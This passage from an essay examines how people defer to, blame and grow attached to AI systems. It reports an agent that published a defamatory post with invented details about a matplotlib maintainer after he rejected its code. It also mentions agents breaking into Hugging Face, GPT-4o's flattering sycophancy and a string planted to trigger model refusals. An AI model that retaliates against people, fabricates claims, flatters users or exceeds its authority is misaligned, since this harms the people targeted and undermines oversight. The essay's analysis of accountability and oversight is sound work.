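In some conversations, people go much further and let an AI decide what they should believe or do. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer website from 12 to 19 December 2025. One language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. The second model's rating was within one level of a human's in more than 95% of test cases, a fairly loose standard for a four-level scale.

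The study measured whether a conversation had the *potential* to distort someone's beliefs, values or actions, since a transcript rarely shows what the person did next. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, published these approximate rates:

| What happens in the conversation | Mild | Severe | Example of a severe case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI may distort the user's beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 1,300 | It confirms a delusion |
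| The user hands over moral judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 2,100 | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance |
| The user hands over personal decisions or actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 6,000 | The AI makes many of the user's decisions |
| The user treats the AI as an authority | 1 in 175 | 1 in 3,900 | The user calls it "Master" and asks permission |

The figure in the last row is probably too high, because the model also flagged conversations in which users made the AI play the servant. These were the second most common kind in that category.

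Users mostly asked for this guidance themselves, with questions such as "what should I do?", and rarely disputed the answer. They objected somewhat more often to suggested actions than to moral verdicts. People seem to hand over a decision because they want an answer and expect the AI's to be good. Politeness and sympathy don't explain this well, which suggests that much of the deference is a choice rather than a social reflex. It can still weaken oversight, for example when a clerk asks the agent "Is it safe to approve this?" and follows the answer, which lets the agent approve its own work.

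Sharma and colleagues found that about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. The study can't show how carefully people check the work of coding agents, because it focused on personal beliefs and decisions that involve a person's values, and its scale treats help with technical tasks as harmless. The researchers would normally not count a programmer who accepts 300 lines of code without reading them.

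Its findings on user ratings are more relevant to oversight. In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average. Approval was well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, often because they had come to regret it. But users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings.

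If deferential clerks rate the retailer's agent in the same way, the IT manager may see the highest scores where people have checked least. Politeness may raise the scores further. Asking again a month later, when customers have had time to complain, would help, but it wouldn't reveal errors that nobody had discovered by then.

### From a laboratory robot to a running agent

The switch-off experiments are weak evidence of how people would behave at work. Participants lost nothing by leaving Nao on, whereas the retailer loses more customer records every minute its agent keeps running. None of these experiments made people choose between sparing a machine and preventing damage. Researchers could test that choice by paying participants a bonus that shrinks the longer the robot stays on. Many of those who left Nao on would probably switch it off then, though a few might not.

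Participants may also have tried to guess what the experimenters wanted. Both groups in Horstmann's experiment heard the same announcement, so its wording alone can't explain why 13 people in one group left the robot on and only one person in the other did. But a robot that suddenly begs to be left on is a strong hint that its reaction is part of the test. The Register reports that a couple of participants left it on because they didn't want to ruin the experiment.

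In a company, the person who stops an agent may never have talked to it. The retailer's IT manager sees the agent as one line in a list of running programs and would not see any plea it produced. The manager will probably feel less reluctant to stop it than the clerk, but also knows less. Only the clerk recognised that two of the "duplicates" were a mother and daughter. The retailer should therefore let either the clerk or the manager stop the agent without asking the other.

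Stopping an agent is also usually less final than participants believed switching off iCat was, because a company can often pause a run and resume it later. Stating this on the button might help a hesitant clerk. It would also help with practical fears, which may well be the bigger obstacle in an office. A clerk has good reason to hesitate if the manager will ask why the work is late.

Even when people hesitate, the delay is often too short to matter much. The objection in Horstmann's experiment added about five seconds, which makes almost no difference if an agent deletes a few records an hour, or if it wipes everything before anyone notices, as at PocketOS. It would be far more serious if people refused to stop the agent at all, or followed its judgment and never noticed that anything was wrong.

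The retailer could run a drill to find out which of these happens in its own office. It would give the agent a copy of the database, plant an obvious error in its plan, and record whether the clerk notices, how long they take to stop the run, and what reason they give for any delay. Repeating the drill with an agent that objects to being stopped would show whether its objections affect the clerk's response when they believe real customers could be harmed.

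## Feeling wronged by an agent, and who gets the blame

People who feel wronged usually want someone held responsible. If the garden machinery retailer's agent rejects a customer's valid warranty claim, the customer may feel as cheated as if an employee had rejected it, although the agent gains nothing by refusing and nobody can punish it. Experiments suggest that people are generally somewhat more lenient with a machine than with a person who treats them the same way. The difference varies widely between experiments and may depend on whether anyone stands to gain from what the machine did.

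### Unfair offers from people and computers

Researchers often study reactions to unfairness with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept one dollar out of ten. Many people reject such an offer, giving up a dollar to deprive the other player of nine.

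Sanfey, Rilling and colleagues (2003), in *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, scanned the brains of 19 people while they considered offers to split $10. Before the scan, participants met ten people who they thought would each make them one offer. A computer made ten more. The researchers had fixed every offer in advance, and both sets contained the same five even splits and five unfair offers of one to three dollars. Participants accepted all the even splits. They rejected offers of one or two dollars significantly more often when they thought a person had made them. Unfair offers attributed to people also produced more activity in the anterior insula, a brain region associated with disgust and anger, than those from the computer.

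Later experiments have found gaps of very different sizes between how often people reject offers from humans and from computers. In *Money talks* (2014), 28 people rejected 34% of offers from humans and 18% of offers from computers. These averages include even splits, which participants rejected only 5% of the time, so the gap for unfair offers alone was larger, at least about 20 percentage points. In *There's Something about a Fair Split* (2012), 50 people rejected 33.2% of unfair offers when the proposer chose them and 30.5% when a computer chose in the proposer's place. In *Agency matters! Social preferences in the three-person ultimatum game* (2013), where a third player had no say, participants accepted 53% of a computer's offers and 52% of a person's.

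The results may be mixed partly because rejecting a computer's offer often costs nobody else anything. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (2023) reports that people rejected 33.3% of unfair offers when this also cost the proposer money, but only 6.5% when the proposer lost nothing. If people rejected offers mainly to vent their anger, they should have rejected far more when the proposer lost nothing. A computer has no use for its share, so people may see little point in taking it away. In the 2012 experiment, however, a human proposer presumably still profited from the computer's choice, and people rejected the computer's unfair offers nearly as often. This comparison is loose, because the experiments differed in other ways too.

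If the explanation is right, customers will be more willing to make the effort to complain about an agent when someone could lose something as a result. The retailer can lose money and customers, so it matters that people know whose agent they are dealing with.

### The outrage gap

Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, ran eight studies about companies that discriminated against women in hiring. Participants included ordinary internet users and a group of tech workers. People were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, and they were also less inclined to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable.

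Bigman and colleagues attribute the gap to perceived motive. Discrimination outrages people partly because they see prejudice behind it, and they are less likely to see prejudice in an algorithm. Companies also got less credit for reducing inequality when an algorithm had done it than when employees had.

The participants only read about these decisions, and the meta-analysis by Zhou and colleagues found that the gap in attributed responsibility was much larger in imagined encounters than in live ones. The algorithms also gave no reasons of their own. An AI agent can write paragraphs of reasons, and if those reasons look spiteful, people may no longer excuse it on the grounds that it has no motive. The hiring studies don't show whether that happens.

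### Blaming the agent, the operator or the developer

When an agent causes harm, people can blame the agent, its operator or its developers. *The AI agent that bit back*, an analysis from HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute, points out that agents cannot be accountable as long as they lack legal personhood.

*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) combines a review of 15 papers with interviews with 27 AI professionals. One interviewee, a computer science professor, compared AI to a dog, whose owner gets sued if it bites someone. A machine learning engineer suggested that developers might say they were only using somebody else's component, as Boeing might blame a supplier. The study concludes that companies can solve some of these problems by naming a responsible person. But no reform can make an AI system experience punishment, so the law would have to make people liable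 regardless of fault, or restrict where agents may operate.

The words people use for an incident can also shift blame. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that calling such agents "rogue" directs investigators' attention to the model's behaviour and away from management's decisions, which helps the company defend itself. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general had opened inquiries by early November. Later that month, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported.

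The word "rogue" may have softened the blame in that case, but everyone knew which company had run the agents. Blame is harder to assign when people can't identify the operator.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh refused an AI agent's contribution to matplotlib, and the agent published an attack on his character. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, free graph-drawing software that people download about 130 million times a month. His *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) and its three follow-up posts are the main sources for what happened.

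The agent went by MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, free software for running agents on one's own computer. On 10 February, it proposed a small change that would make one operation 24% to 36% faster, according to Longterm Wiki's archived copy of the request, *PR #31132*. Shambaugh had found the improvement, measured those speedups and written it up as an exercise for new programmers, which took him longer than making the change would have.

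Shambaugh closed the request. Matplotlib required a human to show that they understood any new code, and he thought an exercise meant to train newcomers was wasted on an agent. The maintainers later decided the speed gain was too fragile to be worthwhile, so they would have rejected the code no matter who wrote it.

The next day, the agent published a blog post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The agent had searched his past contributions and the wider internet for material. The post accused him of prejudice, speculated that he felt threatened by AI, and presented invented details as facts. *Automated public shaming of open source maintainers* (Larson, 2026) points out that, judging by the website the agent linked to, this happened within four days of its deployment.

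Shambaugh answered the agent in the matplotlib discussion. "I will extend you grace and I hope you do the same," he wrote. He added that such an attack would normally mean an immediate ban, and that whoever had deployed an agent was responsible for its conduct. He explained afterwards that he had written the reply mostly for future agents that would read the page, to show them how to contribute properly. The reply was therefore at least partly an instruction, so its courtesy toward software that had just insulted him is not a clear case of a social reflex.

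A day after the attack, the agent published an apology titled "Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned", in which it admitted that it had crossed a line (heise's *AI Agent Publicly Attacks Developer After Code Change Rejected*). But the attack stayed online, and the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

Shambaugh told his side publicly on 12 February. He asked whoever had deployed the agent to get in touch, anonymously if they liked, and suggested that anyone unsure whether it was theirs check what their AI had been doing.

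The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. They described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did. In a statement that Shambaugh published, the operator described very loose supervision, with messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its code, the operator usually replied something like "you respond, dont ask me".

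The operator denied having ordered the attack or read it before publication. Read literally, one sentence of the statement is an admission that the operator told the agent what to say, but it comes between two denials and is probably missing a "not". When the agent passed on the negative reactions, the operator only told it to act more professionally. The operator kept it running for six days after the attack and did not explain why. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down, and by the time he published the statement, the agent's account on GitHub, where matplotlib is developed, was no longer active.

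### How much the agent did on its own

Nobody outside can verify the operator's account. Shambaugh gave his own odds on three explanations:

| Explanation | Odds | Main evidence Shambaugh gives for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without the operator directing or approving it | 75% | It was active day and night for 59 hours, its long posts followed one another too quickly for a person to have written them, and their style differed from the operator's |
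| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it | 20% | The operator is anonymous, could have sent the agent messages at any time, and waited six days to come forward |
| A human wrote the attack and posed as an AI | 5% | No such attack had happened before, and one study estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents |

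The evidence in the first row is strong against the third explanation but much weaker against the second. An operator could have typed "answer him on your blog" in a few seconds, and the agent would then have worked through the night and written in the same style. The main evidence against such an order is the operator's own word. There are also a few indirect signs, such as the agent's comments mentioning guidance only after the incident and the operator eventually coming forward. The man the agent attacked gives the same odds, though he argues the other side in some detail. Somewhat higher odds for the second explanation would be just as easy to defend.

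Even if the agent acted alone, the operator may have set it up to be combative. OpenClaw agents have a "soul document", a text file that describes their personality. MJ Rathbun's presented it as a programming god and included an instruction not to stand down if it was right, along with a rule against being unpleasant. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was, with none of the elaborate tricks people normally use to get around a model's safeguards.

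The file also included an invitation for the agent to edit it. The operator did not know when the line about not standing down had appeared, so the agent may have written it. Shambaugh thinks it most likely that the operator wrote some lines, the agent added others, and the operator monitored the result only loosely.

The exact division between operator and agent matters more for holding someone responsible than Shambaugh allows. He argues that it matters little to everyone else, because personalised harassment is now easy either way. But one reader of his first post pointed out that blackmail is a crime only if somebody intends it, so an operator whose agent blackmails someone unprompted may escape a charge that a human blackmailer would face. An operator who orders an attack intends it, while one who writes "you respond, dont ask me" is at most careless. Responsibility for the six days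 that followed doesn't depend on this division, because the operator knew by then that the agent had caused trouble and left it running.

### What grievance, sympathy and anger achieved

Shambaugh's grievance helped oversight most by driving him to report what had happened. He spent hours drafting his first post on the day of the attack, and news outlets picked up the story. When he asked for help analysing the agent's activity, Robert Lehmann sent a spreadsheet showing how to do it. Shambaugh built on this to reconstruct the agent's 59-hour run and found that the attack came eight hours in. A calmer person might have ignored the insult and never produced this record.

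Publicity also put pressure on the operator, who mentioned "the mob" in their statement. It is impossible to know whether that pressure made them come forward. It didn't work quickly, and it didn't get the attack taken down. As far as Shambaugh's posts show, the operator faced no consequences apart from criticism directed at their pseudonym.

Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog instead of to his account or the full discussion. This is his impression, since he did not count the comments or sample them systematically. Some of the comments may not have come from people. One commenter under his second post introduced itself as an OpenClaw agent, though it supported him.

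A reader could side with the agent without feeling sorry for it, because its argument that projects should judge code on merit could be convincing whoever made it. But some readers did sympathise. One commenter under Shambaugh's first post described the attack as the emotional outburst of a conscious mind and praised the apology as a way of taking responsibility. Anyone who believes the agent has already taken responsibility has less reason to ask who was running it.

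Anger at the agent could just as easily fail to reach its operator. Some people tried to sabotage the agent. According to two of Shambaugh's readers, they filled its pages with a string of text that makes Anthropic's models refuse to respond. Shambaugh had noticed that chatbots often broke off when he asked them to research the case. He attributed this to their safety filters, but the two readers thought the string was the cause. If they are right, the saboteurs made it harder to investigate what the agent had done.

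Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues describe why the agent attracted so much of the attention. Earlier research on blame usually assumed that people know both that they are dealing with a machine and who operates it. Here the agent had a name, a blog and accounts on several sites, while its operator was invisible. Observers had nobody else to blame, even if they wanted to. (The study puts the time before anyone could identify the operator at over a week, slightly longer than Shambaugh's six days.)

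After the operator spoke, readers shifted their blame from the agent to the operator. In the comments on Shambaugh's fourth post, several mocked the idea of a social experiment, and one compared the operator to someone who pulls a trigger without looking and then denies any fault. A few blog comments are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the idea that people direct their anger at whoever is visible to them. Revealing who runs an agent may therefore do more to redirect blame than telling people to stop treating agents as human.

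Victims also differ in how well they can respond. Shambaugh already knew how such agents worked, so he did not have to fear that an obsessive human was after him. He had removed much of his personal information from the internet, and he had the time and skill to answer within a day. The woman whose warranty disappeared from the retailer's database has good reason to be angry, but she probably has no audience and is unlikely to get help.

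### Why reputation doesn't restrain an untraceable agent

Shambaugh thinks the case exposes a gap in how people keep one another honest, and he illustrates it with a second incident. The news site Ars Technica published an article about the attack that quoted him saying things an AI had made up. The site withdrew the article and admitted the error, and the reporter apologised. Readers knew whom to blame, and they left more than 1,300 comments under the site's statement. Ars Technica depends on its readers' trust, so their displeasure gave it a reason to be more careful.

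Nothing comparable works on the agent, because it has no income or career to lose and its operator can edit, copy or rename it. Criticism can change what the operator does only if people know who the operator is, or if the operator cares. In this case, the operator learned of the public criticism from the agent's own reports and advised the agent to act more professionally.

The agent's account later posted a comment disputing the operator's responsibility, on the grounds that a boss can warn or dismiss a subordinate but an operator can do little except add a line to the agent's instructions. Shambaugh found the comment confused, though he thought it explained the underlying problem well. The comment is wrong about what operators can do. This operator could have switched the agent off, taken away its accounts, or required approval before it published anything. Requiring approval might not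 have helped, since someone who doesn't want the agent to ask questions would probably approve its drafts without reading them.

An agent can acquire a bad reputation of its own, but it can easily escape that reputation by taking a new identity. Even if maintainers everywhere had learned to reject anything from MJ Rathbun, the agent could have returned under another name. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) cites a security researcher's demonstration that a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts on Moltbook, because the site did not limit how fast anyone could sign up.

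Developers have reputations to protect. Geerling (2026) complained in *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet* that OpenAI had just hired OpenClaw's creator to work on agents for everyone. But OpenClaw's licence disclaims all liability, and the companies whose models the agent used each saw only part of its work. Public pressure might persuade developers to ship more cautious default settings, but it can't make them supervise software that already runs on hundreds of thousands of personal computers.

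### Tying agents to their operators

Shambaugh wants platforms to enforce rules that would let people identify AI agents, trace them to their owners and hold those owners liable. He doesn't work out the details in his posts. In a simple version, a platform such as GitHub would let an agent open an account only if a person or company registered as its operator and confirmed a way to reach them. Other users would see that the account belonged to an agent. If the agent attacked someone, the platform would forward the complaint to the operator, suspend the account if nobody answered, and identify the operator if a court ordered it to.

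Shambaugh already knew he was dealing with an AI and needed to know whose it was, but the disclosure duty in Article 50 of the EU AI Act does not require an agent to name its operator. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues add that there is dispute over how, if at all, the Act applies to open-source agents like this one.

Registration would reduce privacy. Many people have good reasons to write software or publish under a false name, and a list linking every agent to its owner would attract hackers and governments. Operators could also face harassment. Shambaugh found clues to this operator's location and background but kept them to himself because he did not want to start a witch hunt.

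He also used a method that protects privacy better. To stop people from falsely claiming to operate the agent, he asked the operator to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This proves control of the account without revealing a name. A platform could use the same technique to confirm that every agent has a reachable operator, and would need a real identity only if a dispute went to court. But if the platform never collected a name, it would have none to give the court.

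Evasion is the harder objection. OpenClaw is free, some of the models it can use are open-source, and nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded. Joining Moltbook required only an unverified X account. According to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research*, the security company Wiz found about 17,000 human owners behind the site's agents, or one for every 88 agents. That makes roughly 1.5 million agents, far too many to check by hand. A harasser could also avoid the rules for agents by posing as a human. Platforms would therefore have to act on how accounts behave, regardless of what their owners declare.

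One of Shambaugh's readers suggested that a project could charge agents the equivalent of $100 in bitcoin for each submission, which would discourage careless operators without anyone having to identify them. Another reader replied that a determined agent might extort the money from somebody. A more ordinary problem is that the fee would deter a student with a useful agent more than a well-funded troll. A refundable deposit would be fairer, though someone would have to decide what behaviour earns the refund.

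It is hard to say how much effort any of this is worth, because so much of the discussion rests on one case. Matias (2026), who studies behaviour on online platforms, was still asking in November whether anyone was collecting examples of harassment by agents. Without such a collection, nobody can tell whether most attacks come from careless operators, whom registration might reach, or from malicious ones, who would avoid it.

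The matplotlib case suggests that a registration scheme would need to do more than forward complaints, since this operator heard about the trouble from the agent itself and carried on. Suspension would have worked faster, because GitHub hosted both the agent's account and its blog and could have cut off both without knowing who the operator was.

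## Attachment to AI systems and resistance to their withdrawal

Users sometimes resist a company's decision to withdraw an AI system. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and brought it back within days after users protested. Some had lost a useful tool, while others wrote as if a friend had died. Withdrawal is the most thorough check on a faulty system, so it matters how users become attached to AI systems and how far companies should give way to their protests.

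### One-sided relationships

Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the term "parasocial" in 1956 to describe how audiences felt about radio and television performers. A presenter who chats to the camera as if to a friend can make viewers feel that they and the presenter know each other. Viewers may become loyal to the presenter and look forward to the next programme. The relationship is parasocial because the presenter doesn't know about it or return it.

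Researchers usually measure these relationships with questionnaires. A widely used scale from the 1980s, for example, asked television viewers whether they missed their favourite newscaster when he or she was on holiday. Researchers studying chatbots ask similar questions, such as how sad people feel when a conversation ends.

Unlike a newscaster, a chatbot answers its users and may remember what they said last week, so some researchers think the term "parasocial" no longer fits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) instead uses attachment theory, which psychologists developed to explain the bond between children and their carers. An attachment figure comforts people in distress and gives them the confidence to explore, and people who lose one grieve and long to have it back. The paper argues that AI companions, unlike most other things people become attached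 to, also make people want to look after them.

The evidence on that last point is mixed. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment in which students texted a chatbot, texted another student or kept a journal. The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to return empathy to a person. Only those who had texted another student were less lonely two weeks later, and they were the most likely to keep up the routine. Li, one of the researchers, suggested that people never get to give a chatbot something back.

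Many researchers still call these relationships parasocial, but the term probably matters less than how the losses differ in practice. When a television series ends, its viewers all lose the same thing and can console one another, while someone who loses a chatbot loses conversations that nobody else had.

### What trials lasting several weeks found

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing word games. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships after 21 days. But the chatbot group reported wanting company more on days 7 and 14, though not on day 21.

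Among individual participants, those who wanted company at the start anthropomorphised the chatbot more, but loneliness did not predict anthropomorphism. Those who anthropomorphised it more said it had a greater effect on their social lives, mostly for the better. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things runs through a third, anthropomorphism accounted for about 57% of the link between wanting company and reporting a social effect.

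This is weaker evidence than the percentage suggests. Nobody randomised how humanlike the chatbot seemed, so some people may report strong effects from anything they get involved in. The word games support this explanation, because people who attributed more of a mind to the games also reported larger social effects from them, and the link was about as strong as with the chatbot. Only the first step, from wanting company to anthropomorphising, was specific to the chatbot. Anthropomorphism also didn't predict scores on a separate scale of social health.

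In another 2025 trial, by researchers from OpenAI and MIT, 981 people used GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers varied whether participants typed, talked to a neutral voice or talked to an expressive voice, and whether they discussed personal matters. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but they chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use. The trial also had no control group that went without the chatbot, as Guingrich and Graziano point out.

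The best evidence on humanlike behaviour comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They steered the internal activity of one model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. The warm versions joked, simulated emotions and claimed to have had experiences of their own. In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

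People who talked to the warm versions scored about 6 points higher on a 100-point measure of separation distress, which asked how sad they felt when conversations ended. They also saw the AI as more of a friend and less of a tool, by about 14 points. Yet people rated the warm versions no more helpful than the cold ones, and while they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging in the first session, the gap shrank to 4 points by the twentieth. About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one additional person shows this pattern for every 23 who talk to a warm version instead of a cold one.

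Participants became most attached to a moderately warm model, and the warmest one put them off. The researchers estimated that typical models released in 2025 were only a little less warm than the version that produced the most attachment. Letting the model draw on earlier conversations mostly made no difference, although participants who had this feature clearly noticed it.

At the end, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to the AI, although this took extra time. Some of this was surely politeness, which people also show after a brief chat. But the odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single conversation, so politeness probably isn't the whole explanation, though the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials. Separation distress rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. A company that surveys its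 users in an ordinary month could therefore underestimate how they will react when it announces a withdrawal.

In the newest large trial, which is also by far the biggest, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, 2026) asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, while a control group carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, 2026) gives the sample as 12,365 people, half of them in the conversation group. That group enjoyed the conversations but became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood than the control group, and ate dinner alone more often.

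The French trial measured loneliness and wellbeing, so it can't show whether people became attached to the AI. The topic of the conversations may explain the harm better than the humanlike partner. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a warm manner had no detectable effect on wellbeing, but people who discussed emotional matters had slightly worse emotional health after a month than those who discussed politics. Louis Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that talking to an AI may sometimes prolong brooding and leave people less inclined to go out. A control group that wrote about personal matters in a diary would help separate the AI's effect from that of brooding.

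These trials agree more than they appear to. A warm, humanlike manner increases attachment, at least modestly, but nobody has shown that it makes most people's lives better or worse within a month. The participants came mostly from the general population and had been asked to use the AI, whereas people who publicly defend a particular model chose it themselves, and many had used it for more than a year.

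### The removal and return of GPT-4o

GPT-4o had been the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy at the launch. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes users' complaints about broken workflows and a popular post from someone who said GPT-4o had helped them through depression.

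OpenAI quickly restored GPT-4o for paying users, but not for users of the free version. On 8 August, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT Plus subscribers could keep using the model while the company watched how many did, as quoted by Willison (2025). The following week, OpenAI returned the model to the standard menu for all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal (VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*).

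The dispute continued while GPT-4o was available. In September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had picked. Many of GPT-4o's supporters saw this as a way of taking the model away without saying so.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models now had the warmth and creative abilities users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share understates demand, because only paying customers could use the model and they had to select it again for every new chat. Even 0.1% could be hundreds of thousands of people, according to To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* report. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, but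 this time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement.

Even then, the withdrawal was incomplete. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users had begun building their own versions before the deadline. Four days after the retirement, OpenAI stopped offering software developers the version closest to the one that had been in ChatGPT, but it kept other versions of GPT-4o available to them, the newest from November 2024.

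### Mourning a companion or missing a tool

People can protest against losing a model without being attached to it. A novelist whose prompts no longer work has lost something useful, as if a word processor had dropped a feature. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) draws on research about companion apps to interpret the protest as grief rather than a rational judgment that the new model was less capable. The protesters' messages only partly support this interpretation.

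Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from the nine days around GPT-4o's first removal. About 27% expressed attachment, such as describing the model as a friend, and 13% described practical dependence, including 6.3% that expressed both. About two-thirds expressed neither. The posts came from just 381 accounts, and people may exaggerate their grief when they are trying to get a company's attention.

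Wu collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts over a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026. About 40% of the posts with enough text to analyse gave a reason for keeping the model or opposing the changes to it. The table shows how common each reason was among those posts, which could have up to two each.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts giving a reason |
|---|---|
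| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Its conversational style and the quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalised help and a shared working history | 11% |

Attachment was the most common reason, but fewer than half of the posts that gave a reason mentioned it. The two kinds of loss were hard to separate because 63% of the posts that mentioned personalised help or a shared history also mentioned trust or a relationship.

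The percentages are provisional because a language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts, and Wu has so far checked only the coding of reasons. For that check, one person and five models separately coded a sample of 200 posts, and they agreed moderately well on the main categories.

One way to tell attachment from practical loss is to ask whether the user would accept a replacement that does the same job. Someone attached to a companion wants that companion back. One user quoted by Lai had named the chatbot Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui". The test isn't perfect, because a person who has spent months adapting prompts to one model may also have good practical reasons to reject every substitute.

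The trial by Kirk and colleagues separates attachment from usefulness more clearly, because participants became more attached to the warm versions without finding them more helpful. The result doesn't show how many of the GPT-4o protesters were attached, but it suggests that a company cannot prevent such protests just by making the next model more capable.

Losing the choice of model also angered people. Lai found that 28% of posts mentioning a loss of choice also mentioned users' rights, compared with 15% of other posts, but they were not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. About half of the posts that used words such as "forced" mentioned rights, though there were only 31 of these. People may therefore protest an imposed change for reasons that have little to do with attachment, and a company might reduce this kind of protest by giving more warning.

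### A faulty model with loyal users

OpenAI had good reasons to withdraw GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that an April 2025 update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company began to undo the update after three days, but the *Wall Street Journal* report describes the earlier version as sycophantic too. In a statement that Willison quotes, OpenAI also admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

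By February 2026, a California judge had combined 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide or suffered other serious harm. The Human Line Project, a support group, had collected about 300 cases of delusions linked to chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o. That model was the default for so long that it would probably account for most cases even if it were no worse than others. Its known tendency to agree with users is stronger evidence against it.

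According to To Vima, GPT-4o seems to have been both popular and potentially harmful because it could build emotional connections by mirroring and encouraging people. If that is right, users will defend a model with this fault more fiercely than one that is merely unreliable. GPT-4o remained available to paying customers for about six months after its first removal. Attachment can also make a model harder to correct. In Wu's study, about 21% of the posts that made a demand opposed changes to the model's behavior, including safety measures.

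But the users also had a legitimate complaint, because OpenAI had given no warning before removing a product they paid for, and nobody outside the company had any say in the decision. The protest led OpenAI to restore access, show which model was answering, and give users more control over the tone of later models. Of the posts in Wu's study that made a demand, 46% asked the company to explain its decisions and take responsibility for them, which was the most common demand, and 42% asked it to keep or restore GPT-4o.

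The final retirement shows why people might want an explanation. OpenAI publicly cited low usage and better replacements. According to people briefed on the decision, officials said in internal meetings that part of the reason was that the model's potential for harm was difficult to contain. If users had known this, they could have judged whether the risk applied to them and might have found the decision easier to accept. Users also got just 15 days' notice, which is hard to reconcile with the August promise.

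Public protest is a poor guide to whether a model is safe, however, because the people the model has harmed most are the least likely to take part. Some have died, and others may still believe what it told them. Supporters' testimony also deserves attention. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, credits GPT-4o with talking him out of a suicide attempt. Neither the supporters' accounts nor the accounts of harm show how many people the model helped or harmed.

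Users therefore have a stronger claim to a say in how a company withdraws a model than in whether it does. Platformer recommends at least several months' notice, unless there is a risk of catastrophic harm. GPT-4o falls between these cases, because the alleged harm was grave but affected a small share of users. A company in this position could immediately stop new users from choosing the model, explain the danger, give existing users a short period to switch to another model, and help those in distress.

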